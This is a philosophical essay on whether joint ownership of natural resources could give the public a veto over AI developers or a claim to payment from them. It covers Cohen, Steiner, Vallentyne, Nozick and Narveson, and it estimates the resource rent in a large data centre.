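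In Cohen's story Infirm never uses his veto, because refusing would kill him, so he gives it up in exchange for a share of the output. The public is in a stronger position towards an AI developer, because by refusing it would lose only the benefits of the model. Infirm could use his veto if Able had two ways of farming, one that yields 10 but has a one in a hundred chance of killing both men, and another that yields 8 and is safe. He could forbid the dangerous method and allow the safe one, which would give them 4 each. Able could threaten not to work at all, but then he would starve too. Under Steiner's payment scheme Infirm would not have this choice, because a claim on the land's value would not let him pick the method.

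### Does the veto make self-ownership empty?

Able's ownership of himself seems worth very little if he cannot dig a hole without Infirm's permission. Cohen largely accepts this, and provisionally concludes that joint ownership of the world either determines the whole outcome, making people's other rights "merely official", or is merely official itself.

Cohen responds that Nozick's preferred society has the same fault. A worker without property owns herself, but she must sell her labour to a property owner on whatever terms she can get. Nozick counts her as free in the sense that matters. Cohen argues that anyone who finds her purely formal self-ownership good enough cannot reject joint ownership on the grounds that Able's self-ownership is purely formal too.

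A libertarian reply, *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, disputes the parallel. It argues that self-ownership is merely formal in every jointly owned world, but under libertarianism only in the peculiar case where one of the only two people in existence owns everything. This seems to overlook that a worker without property, even in a world of many owners, still needs one of them to give her somewhere to stand and something to work on. But the reply is right that the number of owners matters, because she needs only one of them to agree, whereas joint ownership with unanimous consent would require them all to. An AI developer looking for a site would face the same difference.

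Other libertarians, including Tom Palmer and Richard Epstein, have criticised the story of Able and Infirm, and they treat the original ownership of the world as decisive. Cohen's defenders answer that these critics mistake the story's purpose, which is to show that respect for self-ownership does not entail libertarianism. The story can show this whether or not the world was really jointly owned at first. This is a good defence of Cohen's argument, but it also means that the story cannot give the public a veto over AI, because people would have to be joint owners in fact to have one.

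Cohen did think that the ownership of the natural world mattered. In *Once more into the breach of self-ownership*, Cohen (1998) defended the importance of natural resources against the right-libertarian Jan Narveson, who had denied it. He also argued that there is no suitable conceptual or moral distinction between interfering with people and preventing them from doing things. If so, a fence and a veto both restrict somebody's freedom, and a libertarian cannot reject the veto merely because it restricts freedom.

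Vallentyne and colleagues suggest a way to keep self-ownership from becoming completely empty. In two footnotes they observe that a person without permission to occupy any space would be trespassing, and losing rights, simply by existing. Full self-ownership must therefore come with permission to occupy the space one is in, and it prevents others from appropriating the space that a person involuntarily occupies. In a jointly owned world of full self-owners, there would thus be at least one permission that the owners could not refuse. This exception would let Able stand on the land, but not farm it, let alone build a data centre there.

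### Whose consent, and to what

Vallentyne attributes to Grunebaum the milder version of joint ownership, which requires consent only for appropriation. Under either version, the required consent could be everyone's or a majority's. For an AI developer, the four combinations would work as follows.

| Consent required for | Everyone must agree | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Every use | Any one person can stop a training run, along with anything else the developer does with land, air or metal | Most people together can forbid the run or allow it on conditions |
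| Appropriation only | Any one person can stop her from making a site or ore her private property, but not from using it | Most people together can refuse her ownership or attach conditions to it, but cannot stop her from using what she does not claim |

Grunebaum's version leaves people considerable freedom to act but little security in their possessions. In Vallentyne's example, a person may grow and gather apples without asking, but others may take from her pile. A developer would have the same trouble keeping her ore as she would under common use, so she would have a strong reason to seek the public's consent to private ownership. The public could then attach conditions to its consent, such as requiring her to let outside testers examine a model before she runs it on the site.

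A veto over appropriation can therefore give the public a say over use, but only when somebody wants to turn a natural resource into private property. An AI developer who rents a building and buys finished chips takes nothing directly from nature. To influence what she does, the public would have to attach conditions to the ore when it was mined and to the land when it was first claimed, and those conditions would have to bind every later buyer.

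Who benefits also depends on whether decisions require unanimity or a majority. Infirm gets half of the output because nothing can happen without his agreement. If there were two Ables and one Infirm, and a majority could decide, the Ables could vote to use the land themselves and leave him with nothing. Six of the ten people in the earlier example could likewise approve a dangerous model for the income, over the objections of the other four. Those four would still have any complaint they have as self-owners, but their share of the ore would not help them, because majority rule lets the public refuse only as a body, not as individual members.

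### What a veto would stop

Unanimity among a whole population is practically impossible. Suppose that the world's 8 billion people each own a part of its natural resources, and that each consents to a project independently of the others with probability 0.999999. The probability that all of them consent is

0.999999^8,000,000,000 ≈ e^−8,000,

which is a decimal point followed by more than 3,400 zeros. On average 8,000 people would refuse. For unanimity to be as likely as not, each person's chance of refusing would have to be as low as about one in 11.5 billion. People do not really decide independently, and unanimity would be less remote if they tended to follow one another. But a single stubborn person would still be enough to stop the project.

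The same arithmetic applies to a hospital, which also needs land, metal and power. If people were a thousand times less likely to object to a hospital than to the project above, an average of about 8 of the 8 billion would still refuse, and the hospital would have roughly one chance in 3,000 of going ahead. AI safety laboratories would need everyone's permission too. Requiring unanimous consent would stop dangerous models, but only because it would stop almost everything.

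A refusal also would not show that the project was dangerous. B could refuse an enclosure that made him better off in order to get better terms, and any of the 8 billion owners could do the same to a developer. Economists call this the holdout problem. Unlike the payment views, unanimous consent lets a frightened neighbour block a project, but it gives the same power to someone waiting for a higher offer.

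Majority rule solves the holdout problem, since 8,000 refusals among 8 billion people could not block a decision. It does less to reduce the burden of asking for consent. Vallentyne calls a requirement of collective consent for all use "crazy", and people who needed majority approval for each walk and each breath would indeed be no freer than under a single owner. Grunebaum's version avoids that problem. Vallentyne also criticises it for the burden of asking, but that objection is weaker against a public vote on a few very large data centres than against a vote on every garden.

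Future people cannot consent under any of these rules. If they are also joint owners, and everyone's consent is necessary, nobody may ever use any ore. If only the living count, the owners who decide may not be the people who bear the consequences. Trustees could act for future people, but a project would then go ahead on the trustees' judgement rather than the owners' consent.

### A veto over large or dangerous uses

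A more plausible proposal would require consent only for very large or very dangerous uses, and would let a majority give it. People could then walk, breathe, farm and build most hospitals without asking. But this limit has to come from some principle other than joint ownership, because someone who owns part of a house may object to a small alteration as well as a large one.

A defender of the veto could limit it by size, accepting Vallentyne's point that nobody needs permission to take a fair share and requiring consent only for the excess. In the ten-person world, where an equal share is 10, the developer would need the public's approval for 30 of the 40 she holds. This rule would not interfere with ordinary life, but it would be a poor test of danger. A large hospital might need consent because it exceeds its founders' shares, while a developer with a few efficient machines could train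 a dangerous model without exceeding hers.

Cohen's discussion of Locke suggests a different limit. Locke imagines a man who drinks from a river and leaves plenty of water for everyone else. If someone asks what entitles him to the water, Cohen thinks his best answer is that nobody has good reason to complain, since nobody is worse off. Perhaps people need permission only when their use of a resource gives others good reason to complain. The developer of a dangerous model would then need permission, while the drinker and the walker would not. But almost any building gives somebody a reason to complain, if only because it occupies land they could have used, so the hospital would again need consent.

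Vallentyne's version of the Lockean proviso offers the most promising starting point. He applies the proviso to use as well as to appropriation, so nobody may destroy, ruin or monopolise more than her fair share of natural resources, even if she claims to own none of them. A catastrophe that made much of the earth uninhabitable would ruin more than one developer's share. Vallentyne would enforce the proviso through compensation. To create a veto, the proviso would also have to require a person to get consent beforehand if she could not compensate the others should the worst happen. None of the left-libertarians discussed here proposes this rule. It would separate most hospitals from the most dangerous models without relying on size, because a hospital's founders could normally pay for any land they spoiled, whereas nobody could pay for a ruined planet.

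Someone would still have to decide which models are that dangerous. Fried points out that the old legal maxim against using one's property to harm others does not settle such disputes, because which effects count as harm is partly a moral question. Requiring everyone to agree would bring back the holdout problem, while letting a majority decide would make the limited veto work much like an ordinary licensing law for dangerous technology.

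The justification would differ because joint owners would be setting terms for the use of their own property. Unlike the state in Vallentyne's theory, they could refuse a model they thought too dangerous without proving that it violated anyone's rights over her own body. Owners who lived far from any danger could also vote against it.

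## The right-libertarian case against common ownership

Right-libertarians deny that the public has any title to the natural world, which both a veto and a payment presuppose. On their view, land, gas and ore were originally unowned, so the first person to claim them takes nothing that belonged to anyone else. If they are right, the developer in the ten-person world needs no one's consent for the resources she holds, and there is no basis for most of the 30 a year Steiner would charge her.

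Right-libertarians disagree about whether a person who takes natural resources owes anything to others. Vallentyne lists the economist Murray Rothbard and the philosophers Jan Narveson and Edward Feser as radical right-libertarians, who place no fair-share condition on taking resources. Nozick imposes a weak one.

### The first user's title

In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard (1978) argues by elimination. Either the first user owns a piece of land, or some other group does, or the whole world does in equal parts. He thinks the third option is impossible in practice because nobody could control a four-billionth part of every acre on earth. Instead, he argues, a small oligarchy would control the land in the world's name.

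This is a reasonable objection to joint ownership but a weak one to the payment views, since a person can receive a dividend without supervising any land. Rothbard has a better argument against George, who held that people can own what they make but not land, because nobody made it. Rothbard replies that nobody makes matter of any kind. A sculptor transforms clay she did not create, and a steelmaker transforms iron ore. A homesteader who clears and fences a field does the same in principle, so if the sculptor's work entitles her to the statue, the homesteader's work should entitle him to the field.

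Vallentyne denies that work alone creates ownership. In *Peter Vallentyne's Response to "Mack on Locke on Property"* (2013), he imagines secretly planting tomatoes on someone else's land. He would own neither the land nor the tomatoes, because what a person's labour earns depends on who already has rights in the thing she works on. Rothbard's comparison therefore assumes that the field was free for the taking, which is the point in dispute. Horn (1984), in *Libertarianism and Private Property in Land*, also finds the idea of mixing labour with a thing too vague to settle who owns it. It is unclear, for example, whether drilling one well would give a company a whole gas field, since the well transforms very little of it.

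Feser, whom Vallentyne (2007) quotes in *On Original Appropriation*, argues that taking an unowned resource is not unjust, because an injustice needs a victim and the taking has none. The developer could have wronged a neighbour by taking the gas field only if the neighbour had a right to it, and nobody had a right to it because it was unowned. This argument does not depend on labour.

Vallentyne agrees that the field was unowned and that anyone could use it. But he distinguishes the rights people have over a thing from the rules by which those rights change. Suppose A waters a wild apple tree and goes away, B comes to pick the apples, and A drives him off by force. Whether A has wronged B depends on whether watering the tree made it hers. The fact that the tree was unowned does not settle this, because it is consistent with different rules of acquisition. A person might acquire an unowned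 thing by staking a claim to it, by staking a claim and leaving enough for others, or by the king's decision. This reply defeats Feser's argument as stated, but Vallentyne adds that it does not show the no-proviso view to be false.

Feser later changed his position, and in *Classical Natural Law Theory, Property Rights, and Taxation* (2010) he grants everyone a minimal claim over natural resources. He still denies that this amounts to common ownership, because people do not collectively have the right to exclude others from a resource, sell it or destroy it. Even his earlier article was less permissive than Vallentyne's label suggests. In a post that First Things excerpted as *Self-ownership and Natural Rights*, he recalls defending a limit, proposed by the philosopher Eric Mack, on using property in ways that nullify other people's powers. His example is a castaway who wakes on a beach to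 find that someone else has fenced him into a plot seven feet by four and claimed the rest of the island.

The economist Israel Kirzner offered a different reason for dropping the proviso. As Vallentyne reports it, Kirzner held that someone who discovers a resource, or a valuable new use for a known one, creates an economic resource. Vallentyne accepts that people owe nobody a share of what they create, so if Kirzner is right, the proviso would not apply in many cases. Vallentyne rejects Kirzner's claim, but both times he mentions it, he says he has no room to argue the point.

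### Nozick's weak proviso

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) thinks that any adequate theory of acquisition needs some version of Locke's condition. In Nozick's version, a person may not appropriate a thing if this makes others who can no longer use it worse off, unless she compensates them. Others are not worse off in this sense just because they have less left to appropriate or face a new competitor.

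Suppose the other nine people are together 5 a year worse off than they would be if the developer's site, gas field and ore had stayed open to everyone. She owes them 5 under Nozick's proviso, 30 on the equal-share view, and nothing on the no-proviso view. Vallentyne objects that Nozick requires her to pay only enough to leave the others no worse off, and lets whoever came first keep the other 25.

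Nozick expected such payments to be rare, because private property makes people so much more productive that hardly anyone falls below the baseline. But the condition still applies to every later owner's title, as what he calls a "historical shadow". If a man owns one of several water holes in a desert and all the others dry up, he may not charge what he likes, even though the drought is not his fault. The owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. Nozick argues that these owners' rights never extended that far, so the emergency does not override them.

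Someone can believe in limits on what owners do without believing that everyone owns the earth, but Nozick's limits are narrow. He describes a medical researcher who makes a drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher has not violated Nozick's proviso, even if people die without the drug, because anyone else could have had the same chemicals. The proviso covers the harm of losing access to what someone has taken. It would apply to a developer who bought up all the gas and left her neighbours to freeze, but probably not to one whose model endangered neighbours who had plenty of gas.

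### Narveson and Vallentyne

In January 2013 Narveson and Vallentyne debated the matter in a discussion of an essay by Mack on the online forum Liberty Matters. Narveson began with Locke's premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common. Without the theology, he wrote in *Jan Narveson's Response to "Mack on Locke on Property"* (2013), the earth is "just a bunch of stuff" that people can use. He added in *Jan Narveson's Reply to Eric Mack* (2013) that even the theology is circular, because Locke can't know that God gave the earth to everyone equally, rather than to a few favourites, unless he already believes that it belongs to everyone. Narveson also argued that if the basic right is a right to liberty, it requires other people only to refrain from aggression, and he doesn't see how anyone could derive a right to a share of the earth from that.

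Vallentyne replied that he and Narveson both think everyone is at first free to use unclaimed resources. They disagree about how easily a person can lose that freedom when someone else claims a resource. Narveson thinks she loses it at once and gets nothing in return, whereas Vallentyne thinks the claimant may have to pay. He gave the example of a woman who gives her land to her husband on condition that he pay each of their two adult children a third of its rental value every year. Narveson would accept this arrangement, and Vallentyne proposed only that something like it holds for all natural resources.

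*Jan Narveson's Comment on Peter Vallentyne* (2013) identifies the weakness in the example. The wife could attach a condition because she owned the land unconditionally, and on Vallentyne's theory nobody ever owned land that way. The example shows that a title with a charge on it is coherent, but not why the first title to a gas field should carry one. Vallentyne's best answer, in *Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack* (2013), is that every rule of appropriation needs a justification, including the rule that there is no proviso. He finds some requirement of equality plausible on reflection, but he doesn't claim to have proved his own rule and concedes that most people don't share his view.

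Narveson's other objection was that natural resources, merely as natural, are worth nothing. Their value comes from what people do with them, so sharing it out means sharing out other people's labour. In *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson 2* (2013), Vallentyne imagined an auction for control of a water hole among people who all have apple trees to water. Each would bid something, even after allowing for the work of carrying the water. *Jan Narveson's Final Comment on Peter Vallentyne* (2013) dismisses the auction as irrelevant because somebody must already have taken possession of the water hole to sell it. But the auction only measures what control of the water is worth after people have allowed for their own work, and it can do that whoever runs it.

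Narveson and Vallentyne also disagreed about whether latecomers have a complaint. Narveson thought they don't, because only one person can take possession of a particular object. Vallentyne agreed about possession but replied that the complaint is about appropriation, which lets the owner of a water hole keep others away even when she isn't using it. Vallentyne seems right, and a data-centre site is a clear example, because its owner can exclude people for decades.

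Even if Vallentyne were entirely right, the public would get only money. He told Mack that left- and right-libertarians who accept a proviso differ only in "the amount of compensation owed". Narveson would not call a claim to compensation ownership, because *Property and Rights* (Narveson 2010) treats property as a single right to do whatever can be done with a thing and to stop others from doing so.

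### A mineral nobody wanted

Suppose one of the developer's neighbours holds land with a rent of 10, which is an equal share, so she owes nothing. She has also fenced a hillside that nobody would pay to rent, because the mineral in it has no known use. Later, chip makers discover they need the mineral, and the hillside would now rent for 20. Total rent in the ten-person world rises from 100 to 120, and an equal share rises from 10 to 12. Her land now has a total rent of 30, so on the equal-share view she owes 18 and keeps 2 of the new 20. Under Nozick's proviso, she owes whatever the others would have made by digging there if the hillside had stayed open, say 3.

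| View | Developer owes on her original holdings | Neighbour owes after the chip makers' discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No proviso | 0 | 0 |
| Nozick's proviso | 5 | 3 |
| Equal-share view | 30 | 18 |

Narveson's argument about labour does not support this neighbour's claim. If work and ideas gave the mineral its value, they were those of the chip makers, who now have to pay her. Kirzner's argument doesn't support her claim much either, because she didn't discover the use or, we may suppose, the mineral. Her only remaining argument is that she was there first. Vallentyne replies that no human being created the resource, and that there is no reason why the lucky person who claims it first should reap all the benefits.

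The reply is less convincing against a prospector who searched for ten years. She did something useful, and a rule that took nine-tenths of the rent from every find would discourage people from looking. A left-libertarian could let her deduct the cost of the search, but it is hard to say how much of a deposit's value comes from finding it and how much from the rock itself. Nozick has a rough answer for someone who finds a new substance in a remote place. At first she deprives nobody, since no one else would have found it. Over time it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so he suggests that her rights might be limited, for instance her right to leave the substance to her heirs.

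Mack makes a subtler objection than Narveson's in *Eric Mack's Reply to Peter Vallentyne 2* (2013). He imagines ten people beside a heap of ten acorns. If they have an equal natural right to the earth, each should get one acorn. But the earth also contains fish, berries and "ugly sticky stuff" that people now call oil reserves, so left-libertarians divide the market value of resources instead. Mack argues that resources acquire a market value only once people have ideas about how to use them, and by then they are no longer the raw earth to which anyone might have had an equal right.

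In the hillside example, this distinction seems to matter less than Mack thinks. If the ten people had divided the raw mineral like the acorns, each would have owned a tenth of it before anyone knew what it was for. When the chip makers arrived, each tenth would have rented for 2, which is what the neighbour keeps on the equal-share view. The rent also depends on the mineral's scarcity as well as on ideas. If every hillside contained the same mineral, the rent would be close to zero however valuable the chips were.

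The other nine did nothing to earn the money either. When nobody can claim it through labour, the choice is between giving the windfall to whoever was there first and dividing it equally. Equal division seems fairer here, but that judgement is about windfalls, and it supports a smaller claim for the others when the holder did some of the finding.

### Long's alternative

The philosopher Roderick Long accepts self-ownership and rejects both sides' economics. In *Getting Self-Ownership in View* (2019), he calls himself a left-libertarian in the older, anarchist sense and refers to Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne as "common-resource" libertarians. He thinks all property must be an extension of the self. A person makes an outside thing her own by working it into her continuing projects, much as food becomes part of her body. He asks how humanity could claim land that no one has transformed as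 an extension of itself.

He also asks whether common ownership stops at this planet. A limit there looks arbitrary, but without one, a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy would own part of the cornfields of Iowa simply by existing, which he finds absurd. Left-libertarians can probably accept that the civilisation has a share. Vallentyne already allows newcomers on earth to reduce everyone else's fair share, and their origin seems irrelevant. The example is more damaging to joint ownership that requires unanimous consent, since a farmer in Iowa would need permission from Andromeda to farm.

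Long thinks the public can own property, as well as individuals and companies. He argues that people can acquire land jointly by using it together, without any contract. In *A Plea for Public Property*, he adds that the public can receive property as a gift, as when landowners in nineteenth-century England built roads and donated them for free use. He also blames state interference for concentrating productive property in the hands of employers, and expects open competition to spread it more widely. He calls the result "free-market anti-capitalism".

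Long does not discuss AI here, but this view could give some people a real say over it. Villagers who had grazed a common for generations could refuse to let a developer build a data centre on it, whatever she offered. Their right to refuse would come from having made the land theirs, so the rest of humanity would have no part in the decision.

### Objecting as a self-owner

None of these writers thinks that owning something entitles a person to injure others with it. Narveson says that nobody may inflict "wounds, disease, or death" on an innocent person. According to *Does the non-aggression principle prohibit all pollution, including industry, driving, and flashlights?*, Rothbard regarded air pollution that injures people as aggression and denied that its economic benefits excuse it. He compared that excuse to the argument that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive to grow.

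Rothbard's rules of proof make the objection harder to use. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he requires the victim to prove actual harm, and to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this particular defendant caused it. Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter, points out that if a million people pollute at once, nobody can prove which of them caused an injury, so all of them go free. Neighbours who face a one in a hundred chance of death from an AI model would have a similar difficulty, because they have no actual harm to prove until something goes wrong. Other right-libertarians could adopt a looser standard, which would let people object earlier.

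Everyone in this dispute can therefore accept a self-owner's objection to being endangered, but they disagree about whether owning the ore would add anything to that objection. For a right-libertarian, a person whom the model cannot hurt has no standing to object to it. The two sides differ most when the damage falls on things that nobody has claimed. Vallentyne observes that if resources are unowned in the fullest sense, anyone is free to destroy all the plants in the world. Suppose a model's failure killed the fish in an unclaimed sea. People who had expected to live on the fish would have a complaint under Vallentyne's proviso on use, but not under Narveson's principle, because they would have suffered no assault and lost no property.

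## How much of AI's energy, land and minerals is a natural resource

Common ownership covers only what nobody has made. A data centre uses land and water, but its owner spends most of her money on chips, buildings and electricity, which people make. The natural resources are the ore, gas and sunlight used to produce them.

The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of world demand from 1.5 percent to about 3 percent. Much of this electricity goes to computing other than AI. United Nations researchers, cited in Tech Wire Asia (2026), put the 2025 total at 448 TWh and attributed about a fifth of it to AI. They expect AI's share to reach 40 percent by 2030.

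The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the site Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

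### Land and water

Bare land is a natural resource, but developers pay for much more than bare land. The property-data firm Altus Group found that median prices for US data-centre land range from $28,000 an acre, in markets where utilities have committed little power, to $2.8 million in Northern Virginia. In *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices*, CRE Daily reported that Amazon paid $120 million for 44 acres there, which is about $2.7 million an acre. If the ground itself is worth about the same everywhere, 99 percent of the Virginia price reflects what people have built around the plot, above all the power grid.

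The public's claim to that 99 percent is debatable. Resource rent excludes the value of improvements to the plot itself, but a substation across the road isn't one, so the whole $2.8 million counts. A stricter reading would count only the $28,000 that nature supplied. The landowner didn't build the substation, so she has no better claim to the difference than anyone else. But the electricity customers who paid for it arguably have a better claim than humanity at large.

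Charging landowners rent at market value is meant to give everyone a share of the land, but it would put pressure on some of the few people who now have a say over data centres. *Some Farmers Are Rejecting Massive Data Center Buyouts* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports that representatives of a company planning a 2.2-gigawatt project offered 82-year-old Ida Huddleston $33 million for her 650-acre Kentucky farm. She refused, telling them, "My entire life is nothing but the land." Existing law lets her refuse. The equal-share view would too, but she would owe rent based on what others would bid for the land. If the offer were the market price and land rented for 10 percent of its price each year, she would owe $3.3 million a year, less her own equal portion and an allowance for any improvements she had made. Few farmers could pay that much.

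Water in a river or aquifer is a natural resource, but tap water is partly an artifact because someone has treated and pumped it. The UN researchers estimate that data centres consumed 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025, and Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* reports that they forecast 9.3 trillion for 2030. They put the centres' land footprint at 6,900 square kilometres in 2025. Business Standard's *AI data centres may use power equal to 1.3 bn people* describes this as the land linked to the centres' electricity use, so most of it probably lies under power plants, mines and solar farms. Much of the water presumably goes to generating electricity too.

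### Fuel, sunlight and electricity

Gas in the ground is a natural resource, but the price of gas delivered to a power station also covers drilling, processing and pipelines. The price of electricity covers the power station, the wires and the staff as well. Resource rent is only the part of the fuel's price that the owner of the gas field could charge for the gas in the ground.

Sunlight is harder to fit in because the payment for a resource depends on how scarce it is, not on how much of it someone uses. A solar farm uses an enormous amount of sunlight but takes it only from plants that would have grown under the panels, so sunlight has almost no market value apart from the land it falls on. A data centre that ran entirely on solar power would therefore use far more natural energy than its owner would ever pay for.

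Share prices give some evidence of who gains from AI's demand for power. The IEA compared the share prices of energy and AI companies and found no general uplift for the energy sector, because AI is too small a customer. However, makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some energy start-ups did become more closely tied to AI's fortunes. So the shortage has mostly been of things people make rather than natural resources. That could change where developers generate their own power. The IEA expects data centres to use 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States, and a developer who also owned the gas field would hold the natural resource directly.

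### Minerals

A graphics processing unit, the kind of chip used to train most large AI models, contains at least 20 minerals, according to Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap*. The data centre around it needs copper and aluminium in much larger amounts. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* quotes an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will need 512,000 tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon in 2030, each equal to about 2 percent of world demand for that material in 2024. The share is 3 percent for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and 11 percent for gallium.

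Gallium in its natural state is worth very little, although it would seem to give the public its best claim because data centres will take so much of it and China produces 99 percent of the world's supply. Schnebele (2026), in the US Geological Survey's *Gallium*, estimates that bauxite, from which refiners recover most gallium, contains an average of 50 parts per million. A refiner must therefore process at least 20 tonnes of ore for each kilogram, and does so mainly to make aluminium. The world's bauxite holds more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand times the 900 tonnes that refiners produced in 2025, so the scarce part is the refining.

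That entire output was worth about $520 million at the average US import price of $580 a kilogram. A one-gigawatt data centre spends more than that on electricity each year.

Rare earths are similar. The IEA finds that, outside the leading producer, new mines could supply nearly 50,000 tonnes a year by 2035, but planned refineries could handle less than 40,000. Copper is the main exception, because the IEA still expects mine supply to fall about a quarter short of demand. An owner of good copper ore can therefore charge for the ore itself as well as for digging it up.

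### The rent in one large data centre

In Epoch AI's model, a typical US data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of buildings and machines spread over their working lives. *The finances of AI*, another Epoch AI page, attributes 60 percent of this cost to servers, which is about $5.1 billion.

The power bill follows from the model's other assumptions. The site needs 1.14 units of electricity for each unit its computers use, mainly because of cooling, and it runs at 71 percent of capacity on average. Over the 8,760 hours of a year it therefore uses

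1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 h ≈ 7.1 million MWh.

At $83.40 per MWh, this costs about $590 million, or 7 percent of the total. The remaining third goes to buildings, networking, land, taxes, maintenance and staff.

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much of this is resource rent. The table gives a rough estimate in millions of dollars a year, using deliberately wide assumptions.

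| Natural input | Assumption (low, middle, high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1,000 acres at $28,000, $300,000 or $2.8 million an acre, renting for 10% of the price | 3 | 30 | 280 |
| Fuel and other energy sources | Rent makes up 2.5%, 10% or 30% of the power bill | 15 | 59 | 177 |
| Metals | Raw metal costs $65 million a year, of which 10%, 30% or 50% is rent | 7 | 20 | 33 |
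| Water | 71 million cubic metres at 1, 10 or 50 cents | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Total | | 26 | 116 | 526 |
| Part of yearly cost | | 0.3% | 1.4% | 6.2% |

The land prices come from Altus Group's range, but the acreage is a guess. The water figure uses the UN researchers' average of about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, which probably counts some water twice because power stations already pay for it. The metals figure is based on an assumed total of $500 million for the site's raw metal, spread over time as Epoch AI spreads the cost of buildings. The rent percentages are also assumptions. The most important is the one for energy, which could differ several times over between a site beside a cheap gas field and one on a solar-powered grid.

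The high estimate depends mostly on land. A developer in Northern Virginia, where the whole price of a plot counts as rent, would owe about nine times as much for her land as at the middle price.

The table leaves out one natural input, the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, which the political theorist Chris Armstrong points out in *Natural Resources* that people are still appropriating. The UN researchers expect data centres to emit 399 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 from using 945 TWh of electricity. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would emit about 3 million tonnes a year. Emission permits at $50 a tonne would add $150 million, more than everything else in the middle column combined. The total would then be about $266 million, or 3 percent of the yearly cost. At $150 a tonne, the high estimate would approach $1 billion, or between 11 and 12 percent.

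The table also leaves out rent paid earlier in the supply chain, such as the rent on the land under a chip factory. Vallentyne's estimate that resource rents make up 15 to 20 percent of GDP in developed countries allows a rough check. If the same share applied to a data centre, the rent across all its inputs would total $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion a year. That share is probably too high for chips, whose price mostly reflects design and manufacture, but the result suggests that the low estimate leaves out a good deal of rent.

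Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If resource rent made up the same share of this spending as it does of the model data centre's cost, the middle estimate would be about $550 million a year, or $1.25 billion with the carbon permits. Both sums are small beside what Anthropic already spends. Divided among 8 billion people, they would provide about 7 cents and 16 cents each per year.

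Even this overstates what the developer would owe. The equal-share view charges whoever holds a resource, so the mining company would pay for the ore and the gas company for the gas. They could not easily pass the charge on, because it falls on the surplus they earn from owning a good deposit and doesn't change the cost of extraction. The developer would still pay the market price for copper, but some of that money would go to the public instead of the mine's owners. She would pay the charge directly only on what she holds herself, usually her site. If she bought the site after the scheme began, she would have paid the seller less for it because the land carried the charge.

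The net version of the scheme is also harder to apply when the holder is a company, because only people who hold more than an equal portion pay. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so if 15 percent of it were resource rent, an equal portion would be about $2,000 per person a year. A company with $116 million of resource rent and a million equal shareholders holds $116 for each of them, and a shareholder would owe nothing unless their home and other property took them over $2,000. If a founder instead held a tenth of the shares, the founder would owe on $11.6 million. To collect more from the company, a left-libertarian would have to treat it as a holder in its own right, and would then need to explain why it gets no portion of its own.

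People who want a large public income from AI tend not to look for it in natural resources. *The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti 2026) proposes a royalty of $2 to $5 for each MWh that large AI data centres use. At the lower rate, the Abilene campus would pay $18 million to $20 million a year once complete, about 4 percent of its power bill. The lower rate is close to the low estimate of energy rent above, $2.10 per MWh. Valenti chose the rate to be too small to affect anyone's decisions, and accepts that it would raise only $1 billion to $5 billion a year worldwide by the end of the decade. He expects the substantial revenue to come from a separate levy on very large profits. Most of those profits would come from artifacts and labour, so the equal-share view gives no ground for claiming them.

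### Does the claim survive manufacture?

A small claim could still matter if it gave the public control over the finished model, since under a property rule even someone who owns one percent can refuse consent. But the public's claim to the ore would first have to still apply after the ore had been turned into something else.

On one view, the public's claim ends once the mining company pays what it owes on the ore. A smelter then buys the ore, and everyone who later buys the copper owns it outright. Steiner holds that a title to a made thing is no better than the titles to the things used to make it. His principle conflicts with the first view only when somebody has not paid, because redress repairs a defective title. On Steiner's view, an unpaid debt remains even after the ore is made into something else.

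Joint owners could try to keep more than a right to payment by attaching conditions to the ore that bind every later buyer, but the ore would be hard to track. Refiners mix ore from many mines, and a chip contains many minerals, some in tiny amounts. Electricity is even harder to track, because nobody can tell which power station supplied a particular machine on a shared grid. Once a power station has burned the gas, no gas is left for a condition to apply to.

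The model itself is further removed from nature than the chips. It is a very large file of numbers, with no copper or gas in it, and its developer can copy it to machines that were not used to train it. Steiner's wording is still broad enough to cover it, because he traces a made thing back through the uses of natural resources that brought it about and does not require the product to contain any of those resources.

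But the owner of something used to make a product seems to have a different kind of claim from the owner of something that becomes part of it. Suppose a carpenter makes a chair from her own wood with a stolen saw. She owes the saw's owner for its use, and perhaps much more, but it would be odd to say the chair is his. If she had stolen the wood, his claim to the chair would be much stronger. The copper in a chip is like the wood, and the gas that powered the training run is like the saw. So if a claim survives manufacture, the public has a stronger claim to the chips than to the model.

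Steiner's account of children contains the best argument for letting a minor natural input determine people's rights over a whole product. He argues that because parents use genetic information that nobody made, the rule for natural resources can restrict their rights over the child and end those rights when the child grows up. The restriction is not a payment, and it doesn't depend on how much of the child's upbringing the genes account for. Someone could argue that because a chip contains ore, the public may likewise restrict what the maker does with the chip.

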